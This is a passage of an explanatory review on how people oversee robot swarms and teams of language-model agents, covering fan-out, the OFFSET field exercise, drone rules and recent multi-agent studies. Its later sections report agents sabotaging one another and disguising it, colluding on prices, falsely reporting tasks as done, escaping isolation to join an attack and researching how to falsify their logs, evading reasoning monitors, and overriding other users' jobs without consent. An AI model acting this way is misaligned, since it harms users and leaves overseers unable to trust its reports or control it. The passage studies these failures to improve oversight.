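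False alarms lower the limit further. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard formula for ignoring them. If each robot in the first example also raised one false alarm per cycle that took five seconds to dismiss, it would need 20 seconds out of every 75. The person could then manage three robots, with a little time left over.

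Performance declines gradually when a team exceeds the limit. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot fell smoothly as teams grew.

### When the machines depend on one another

Crandall and colleagues limit their formula to independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Teams usually meet neither condition, which can make the overseer's job easier or harder. For example, if a drone with a full battery can replace one that is running low, the overseer has one fewer problem to handle.

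For example, suppose four robots are carrying a table, each still needs 15 seconds of help after 60 seconds of movement, and their requests are evenly spaced. All four have to stop whenever one does, so the table alternates between moving for 15 seconds and standing still for 15, and moves only half the time. If the four robots worked independently, with the same person and the same times, each would be working 80% of the time.

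Sycara and Lewis classify commands by how the person's effort grows with the number of machines, borrowing the notation that computer scientists use for algorithms.

| Effort | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | O(1) | Drawing an area on a map for the whole group to search |
| Grows in proportion to the number of machines | O(*n*) | Setting each drone's route, or checking each robot's possible victims |
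| Grows faster than the number of machines | O(>*n*) | Timing several drones' routes for a simultaneous attack |

Two robots pushing a box show why effort can grow so fast. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the person has to make the other push to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again. Fan-out applies only to the middle row of the table. It has little meaning for a command that takes the same effort for ten machines as for a thousand, and it is too optimistic when every correction requires another.

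Constant-effort commands require machines that can coordinate themselves. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), for example, the user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the robots communicate to divide the exploration among themselves. But according to Sycara and Lewis, designers have to fix most of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard for a person to influence later.

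People can improve on a robot swarm's automatic behaviour in difficult surroundings. Sycara and Lewis describe a study in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. In open spaces, a program written for the task did better on its own than people did. In cluttered spaces, people did better than the program when they could select groups of robots and switch them between simple behaviours. They did less well when they could only place beacons that influenced any robot nearby.

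### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. In the exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for printed tags that represented hostile forces, explosives and intelligence. Some tags could disable any vehicle that came too close.

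The commander worked in a building without a view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. After launching a plan prepared in advance, the commander gave orders, such as to survey a building, and usually let the software choose which vehicles to send. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

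Two commanders took turns. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room, and a program used these to calculate a workload score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 scores, about 3%, were that high. The table shows some of the sessions.

| Session | Commander | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
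|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | About 90 physical, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | Second | 91 physical | 16% |
| 16 November, after they left | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17 November, afternoon | First | 31 physical | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | Second | 27 physical | 2.3% |

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to the workload. The first commander was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 physical ones, though the comparison is rough because the researchers had no voice data for 11 November and used an average instead. On 16 November, the pressure to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for the visitors mattered more than their number. Vehicles blocked one another on take-off, and the commander stepped in early instead of letting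 them resolve the conflicts themselves.

Workload also rose when the commanders could no longer give orders to the group, because selecting vehicles by hand took more effort with each added vehicle. The software would assign physical and simulated vehicles to the same order, so when launching a real drone could have endangered the crew, the first commander had to pick out only simulated ones by hand. The commander described feeling "red lined". Tasks that needed several vehicles at the same place and time were harder still. In the last session, a commander ordered five drones to a target that required a joint approach, and only one took off.

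These results make it plausible that one person can direct a very large group, but the sessions with one commander exceeded 100 vehicles only when simulated ones were counted. The session with the most physical vehicles, 140, had two commanders. Batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and many vehicles were disabled early, so the number active at any moment was far below the total.

The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, monitored safety and ran the software that relayed the orders, and from a team member who told the commander which plans and orders to issue. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work into five roles, and its swarm commander planned the mission without directly commanding the swarm. A fair count of people per vehicle would include everyone the operation needs.

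Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Adams and colleagues also could not measure visual workload, which they expected to be one of the main sources of workload, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. For that part of the workload scores, they used an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. They report that the commanders completed their missions, but did not compare the commanders' performance with different numbers of vehicles. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate that the work was a first step and did not show that "everything is OK".

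### Rules for one person and many drones

US aviation rules are moving towards letting one person oversee several drones, but the main rule was still unfinished in early December 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed this rule, called Part 108, in 2025. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, it would let qualified operators routinely fly drones beyond anyone's view without a separate waiver for each kind of mission.

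The FAA's proposed part 108 drone rules depend heavily on autonomy. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) reports that the FAA would not require the person supervising a flight to hold a pilot's certificate, because it expects that person to have little or no involvement. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all flights. The drone-software company AirData says a flight coordinator would watch the aircraft in real time, intervene when necessary, and be allowed to oversee several at once. A legal guide from SkyTrade says operators would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If that reading is correct, manufacturers would largely decide which flights are watched by a person.

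The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. For now, operators use waivers or the existing rules for more complex operations, such as those for drone delivery.

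### Losing track of the machines

Autonomy raises the fan-out mainly by lengthening neglect time. If a drone can fly for an hour before it needs a minute of help, the formula gives 61 drones. A person overseeing 61 drones would work without a break and would have to remember the situation of drones last seen an hour ago. A person overseeing ten would have nothing to do for about 50 minutes of every hour.

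Long quiet periods reduce vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. They can also weaken situation awareness, whose three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose situation awareness when they have too much to do, because tasks compete for attention, or too little, because they become bored and complacent. An operator can therefore miss a problem for several minutes whether overseeing 61 drones or ten.

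The OFFSET exercise provides little evidence about boredom. None of the 12,181 scores fell into the range for too little work, but the method filled in missing measurements with averages, which raises low scores the most and could easily have hidden a period of low workload. The commanders often rated their own workload lower than the program's estimates. Their sessions were also eventful, unlike the delivery flights that the FAA has in mind.

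Over-reliance is a related problem, in which people stop checking an aid because it is usually right. If the program that fires unless someone vetoes it chooses the wrong target once in 200 times, a careful operator checks 199 correct choices for every wrong one, and each check takes time away from the other drones. Checking less is a reasonable response, but it removes the protection that the veto was supposed to provide. Cummings and Mitchell did not measure how often people missed wrong choices, but they found that the firing program left people unaware of other problems for long enough to lower the predicted fan-out by more than a third, even though it had taken over much of their work.

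This is a serious problem for plans to give one person many highly autonomous machines. The times in the formula may come from normal operation, but the person is there mainly for abnormal cases, when problems take longer to understand and several machines may need help at once. A storm, for instance, can affect every drone in an area. If five drones each need 15 seconds of help, the last one waits a minute.

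### Raising the limit

One remedy is to direct the person's attention to the machines that need it. Sycara and Lewis tested this with simulated search-and-rescue robots that could report their own faults. Operators did better when they received these reports, but they did worse with a display that showed one report at a time, in order of arrival, than with one that listed them all. Every fault took equally long to repair, so the order should not have mattered. Operators apparently did worse because they couldn't see the whole list.

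In a second experiment, the faults took different amounts of time to repair, and one display put the quickest repair first. This order reduces the total waiting time. If three robots need 10, 20 and 60 seconds of help, they wait 40 seconds in total when the person starts with the quickest repair and 140 when the person starts with the slowest. Operators with this display missed fewer victims than those who saw the full list, and made fewer false identifications than those who saw requests in order of arrival. They also seemed to mark victims faster and recover more robots, but those two differences fell just short of statistical significance.

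When several robots need help, the person overseeing them has to weigh what is lost by delaying each repair, as well as how long each repair takes. Sycara and Lewis point out that a robot that has rolled over is useless until someone rights it, while one that keeps searching the same area may still find something. Deciding which alerts are worth an interruption is the same problem.

Adjustable autonomy changes how much the machines do by themselves, depending on how busy the person is. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft and the system adjusted its autonomy to their estimated workload, which improved overall performance. Whether this would work in the field depends on how accurate the estimates are, and at Fort Campbell stress distorted them. On the day visitors came, the program scored the second commander as physically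 overloaded at times when the commander was hardly moving. A system that used such scores might take work away from someone who was only nervous.

A simpler adjustment is to let operators decide how long to spend with each robot. When they have time to spare, they can spend longer with a robot than it needs, so that it can run unattended for longer when they get busy. In Sycara and Lewis's mathematical model, mixing long and short interactions was never worse than always using one kind.

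Adding overseers works best when the machines are independent, because each person can take some of them and ignore the rest. If the machines work as a coordinated team, the overseers have to coordinate too. In the last OFFSET session, two teams shared the town, and two commanders split their team's part into eastern and western areas. One found this easier than commanding alone, but the other found it harder because they had to talk more and work out who had caused things that happened near the boundary. The researchers measured only the first commander's workload, which stayed in the normal range, so there is little evidence that sharing the job helps.

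Armies have long divided oversight by level of command. In the battalion that Wilkins and colleagues studied, no commander had to follow more than a handful of units directly. This arrangement depends on commanders at each level noticing the problems at that level. It is weakest where two units meet, as when the platoon in the simulated battle strayed towards its neighbour.

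## What changes when the machine members are language-model agents?

Most of the monitors described so far compared events with a written plan or a library of plans, and treated members' reports and messages as true. Teams of language-model agents often work without a fixed plan or a known set of actions, and their reports are sometimes false. But they produce far more text for a monitor to read.

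### What the earlier methods relied on

A team of agents may start with only a goal. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents received the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs, along with a forum for coordinating. They chose where to search, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Nobody had written down this division of labour beforehand, so a monitor would have had nothing to compare it with.

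Agents may not keep to the plans they make. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents tasks lasting 50 rounds or more in an online fantasy game. The agents had different roles and abilities and could not see one another's internal states. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks, and one recurring failure was that teams could not keep to a shared plan from one round to the next. All four were smaller or older models, so current ones may do better.

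The possible actions are also hard to list. A simulated attacker in Kaminka and Tambe's tests could fly or land, whereas an agent with a command line can run any program it can write. This undermines their key-agent guarantee, which holds only if each member's true plan is among the candidate plans.

Finally, an agent's report may be wrong. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents in a live laboratory for several weeks and found that some reported a task as done when it was not. For example, an agent reported that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. OVERSEER treated a single message as certain, which would be a mistake with such agents.

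### What is easier

OVERSEER could interpret only messages in a known format. A language model can read ordinary text, so it can follow a discussion where nobody labels the start and end of each step.

A monitor also has more text to follow. Anthropic advises teams that include agents to hold discussions in open channels and write down every decision, because an agent has no access to hallway conversations. One of its engineering teams keeps a roster of people and agents that lists what each is responsible for. These practices are meant to help the agents, but they also give a monitor some of the information a shared plan would have provided.

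Language models can search records on a scale that people cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be closed off. A first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person more than 75 working years at a minute each. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

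Logs help only if somebody searches the right ones, though. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of tests that also had internet access, and that set contained one of the four incidents.

Agents may also communicate through an unintended channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to share a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. A monitor designed for isolated agents doesn't check relationships between them, so it could read each agent's log and still miss that they had become a team.

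### Agents left to organise themselves

Anthropic also studied agents whose work depended on one another. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. All the games were bad, but how the agents worked together differed considerably between models. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

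Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes into the shared version, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. A monitor that counted merged changes would have rated these agents highly, though they hardly worked together. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

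Agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Making the same choices is harmless until the agents compete for something scarce. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Retrying a rejected request is sensible for one agent, so the fault would have been hard to find in any single agent's log.

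Coordination among agents can also be a problem. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, with instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A monitor could have detected the first kind of collusion by overhearing the agents' messages, but the second only by comparing prices.

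The most serious conflict arose when three agents had incompatible orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles, and some sabotaged the others' work and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those one agent had first locked the others out.

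This was a relationship failure in Kaminka and Tambe's sense, because each agent was pursuing the task it had been given. The original mistake was in the instructions, so an overseer could not have fixed it by stopping only the most aggressive agent. Even an agreement between the agents may need a person's attention. In several runs, agents using Mythos 5 chose between the languages by holding a speed contest, and the agents whose languages lost gave up what their users had asked for.

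### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Agents in an office often work for different people who share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement with five models in 77 simulated scenarios, normally running each scenario 20 times. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a group of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The users had no common goal, so the groups were only loosely teams, but there was usually a compromise that would have served the users reasonably well.

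The table gives results for Opus 5 and then Sonnet 5. In the first two rows, the percentages are shares of the best achievable value. In the third, they are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
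| An overnight computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| Limited time to test and merge code before a release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a group of agents did.

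In the computing-budget task, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value helped. In the code task, Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents the release manager's order of priority and had the lead drop the lowest-ranked change. Agents that knew this order did about as well without a lead.

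Missing information was only part of the problem at the clinic. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed in those scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end, but nobody booked the visit. The agents often offered a later date or an alternative such as a waiting list. The fix was a set of explicit rules that required agents to find urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information that came through another caller, and finish the booking before the call ended.

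More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic had a success rate of 81.0% when they could not message one another and had only the shared patient notes and calendar, compared with 69.5% in matched runs where they could send messages.

The group orders show that a monitor that overhears a message can't assume the receiver had it when acting. In 94% to 99% of the completed orders, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in the text that agent was working from only 47% to 67% of the time, because the agent often placed the order before the message arrived. OVERSEER used a message as evidence about its receivers as well as its sender. With these agents, a monitor would need to check what each one had received before it acted.

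A technical check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages helped with this problem. When the researchers repeated failed runs with this check, the request succeeded in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when they repeated the same runs unchanged. The check therefore accounts for roughly 30 percentage points of the recovery. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun.

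Good group results can also hide conduct that users would object to. In the budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. (Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

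The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because it had every user's request. People from different companies may be unwilling to give one agent all that information. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that several products already let different people's agents work in the same shopping cart or work channel, and those agents may have no appointed lead.

### Who looks after the whole?

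Agents that share a goal can still neglect it. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams produced solutions that worked better but were less ethical than those of single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders, and repeated the comparison with five Claude models.

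In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them with no false alarms would have cost

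(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Since the two targets were incompatible, the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs.

The teams generally accepted more. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An overseer therefore can't tell how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

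Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency for each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents, for example, did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents outperformed teams by 24.1 percentage points, but the gap fell to 3.9 points after the researchers controlled for these behaviours.

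This is good evidence for the explanation, with some reservations. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level. It did the same on the news task, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points short. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead in place of the coder, also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals.

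Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. This is discouraging for an overseer who plans to rely on one check per member, because every part of a program can pass review while the whole program discharges patients who need treatment.

### Which agent made the mistake, and when?

After a failure, the overseer wants to know where it began. An early step towards this was to sort failures into kinds. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced MAST, a classification developed from a close reading of 150 traces and applied to more than 1,600. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the design of the system, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. Human annotators using it agreed closely with one another. The traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the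 frequency of each kind is weak evidence about current agents.

Finding the agent and step responsible for a failure is harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of labelled failures from 127 systems of agents. The responsible step is defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose one agent looks up last year's price by mistake, a second uses it in a correct calculation, and a third approves the result. The first agent is responsible under this definition, although the third could have caught the error.

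The best method in that study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The study used 2025 models, and newer ones may be much better at reading a long log. But better reading would not remove every difficulty. In the sepsis teams, there may have been no wrong step to find, because the problem was that nobody tested the finished program, though any of the nine agents could have.

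In such a case, blame depends on whose job it was. Appointing a safety lead therefore makes a failure less likely and also easier to trace, because the overseer knows whose log to read first. The group orders suggest that a trace also has to show what an agent had received by the time it acted. Otherwise, an agent that ignored a request looks the same as one that had not yet seen it.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

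Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a much larger team that succeeded. Its task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check from beginning to end. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. In September 2026, a researcher and dozens of agents had produced such a proof in 11 days. In the new experiment, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Their proof was one-seventh as long, and they generated about a third as much text. They also used a newer model and could build on 47 results from the first project, so the difference in speed is not all due to team size.

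The team had one lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route, and the necessary definitions. The lead was told to split up and assign the work, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

The database partly served as a shared plan. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what was already done. The agents recovered once they had a shared map linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. The larger team received no such map and had to organise its own records, but the list of 60 statements still gave everyone, including any monitor, a definite measure of progress.

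Programs did the continuous monitoring. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access, and could reach the shared files and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and every file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. These layers partly back one another up. If the classifier lets a harmful command through, the sandbox limits what that command can reach, and the later review may still find it.

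The overseers also did not have to trust any agent's claim to have proved something, because the proof-checking language Lean verified each step. The experiment is therefore a better guide to containing a large team than to judging its work, since no program can verify a business plan or a fantasy game the way Lean verifies a proof. Even ordinary code can pass the available tests without doing what its users need.

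### How far can the overseer trust reports and traces?

An agent's report that it has finished a task is the easiest record to read, but it can be false, as when an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was never really deleted. *Agents of Chaos* also describes an agent that removed its own ability to act without achieving what it was asked to do, yet behaved as if it had succeeded. Such errors matter to an overseer whatever their cause, because the agent would give the wrong answer if asked.

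Newer models seem to report their own work more accurately. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's published tests, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of programming work as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. If Fable 5's rate were the same in everyday work, a team that produces 200 summaries a day would still produce about nine dishonest ones. Group work may lead to other errors. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, 58% of the Opus 5 runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 runs included at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for.

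Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble before the agent acts. This text is useful only if it reflects what the agent is doing. In the tests Digital Applied summarises, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught all the sabotage, but 9.2% went undetected when the model stopped describing its work.

Records of what an agent did are better evidence if the agent cannot change them. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had extensively researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. The safest log is one that a separate system writes and the agents cannot edit. The gateway in the Fermat experiment would be a natural place to keep such a log, since every request to the shared files and database passed through it.

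The monitor can also check some claims directly. If an agent reports deleting a file, the monitor can look for the file. For claims that are harder to check, it can compare several sources, much as Kaminka and Tambe's pilots compared teammates. Anthropic tested whether agents compare sources without being told to. An agent had to choose routes using partly overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent did not know that any scout might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Mythos 5 chose the best route about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

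### When do the checkers share the same blind spots?

Teams often have one agent do a task and another check it, a practice Anthropic recommends. The second agent adds more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through despite the second review.

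Two agents that run on the same model are probably closer to the second case. The agents that gave their work identical names were also prone to identical errors. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects failed in similar ways even though they could have warned one another. Using a different model as the reviewer seems a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments measured how much it helps.

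Reviewers can also miss things because they have the same limited job. Srinivasan and colleagues tested review arrangements that used one model throughout, so shared weaknesses may have contributed. But a safety lead running on that same model did much better than the reviewers. The lead could look at the whole system and change any part of it, while reviewers mostly judged one coder's piece at a time. Giving the checker a different task may therefore matter at least as much as giving it a different model.

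Discussion does not always bring out what each agent knows. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and the group needed each agent's private information to reach the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An overseer who wants independent opinions should probably collect them before the agents talk to one another.

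A checker may also favour the agent it is checking. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether models acted with consideration for one another in seven settings. Two of the five models, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration towards instances of their own model family than towards others. The study did not test whether this makes them more lenient reviewers, but the finding is a further reason not to rely on one model family.

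Mutual monitoring is least useful when the members agree on something the overseer would forbid. Kaminka and Tambe's method detects members who follow different plans, but the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were cooperating. Any of them could have alerted a person. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any tried to report or stop the others. To catch this kind of failure, the monitor has to be outside the team and compare what the members are doing with what the overseer has allowed.

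## Do human overseers catch the errors, and can they answer for the team?

When an agent finishes a task or asks for approval, somebody has to judge whether the work is sound. Recent studies suggest that people who review software agents' work miss many errors, and that they check a smaller share of the work as the agents produce more. Most of these studies cover one person overseeing one or a few agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that actions and messages multiply with the number of agents, so teams are probably harder to oversee.

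### Catching errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent browses the web, runs code and edits files. The program records the agent's steps in text and screenshots so that a person can check them.

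In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, although the basket contained only two of them.

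The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

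For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and linked each entry to the matching step in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old interface | New interface |
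|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Both gains came from correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface. People caught no more errors than before, and they were more confident about the errors they missed.

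The study had only twelve participants, too few for firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand from the agent's trace. The interface showed a green tick where the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, and the researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

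The participants may have been more careful than people are at work. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not take that much trouble in everyday life.

### What developers do in practice

Overseers do more than check finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who used software agents for their jobs. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

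The first is control set in advance. Developers write standing instructions, limit what the agent may do without asking, and list things it must never delete, though some just accept the default settings. The second is joint planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer writes the crucial lines of code by hand when explaining the idea to the agent doesn't work.

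The developers rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. They suspected trouble when a run took unusually long. Some found that they could not steer an agent back once it had gone wrong, so they stopped it and started again.

The developers had most to say about later review, and how much of it they did depended on the work. One approved every line of code that other teams would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing an agent's code was slow because the developers had not written it and knew it only superficially. After each correction, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

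To save time, they used four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Judging the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent may depart from the plan or carry out a step badly |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Tests cover only what somebody thought of testing, and the agent may have written them |
| Skimming the code, explanations and summaries | Small errors slip through, and the agent's account may not match what it did |
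| Trusting the agent with unfamiliar material | The developer is least able to recognise a mistake |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents run on the same model.

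Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Their small sample consisted of heavy users in well-funded companies, interviewed in July and August 2025. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so checking only the result was fairly safe. An agent that works for hours can build a great deal on an early mistake, so skipping real-time monitoring is riskier now.

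### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in code review across a business-software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling.

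The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

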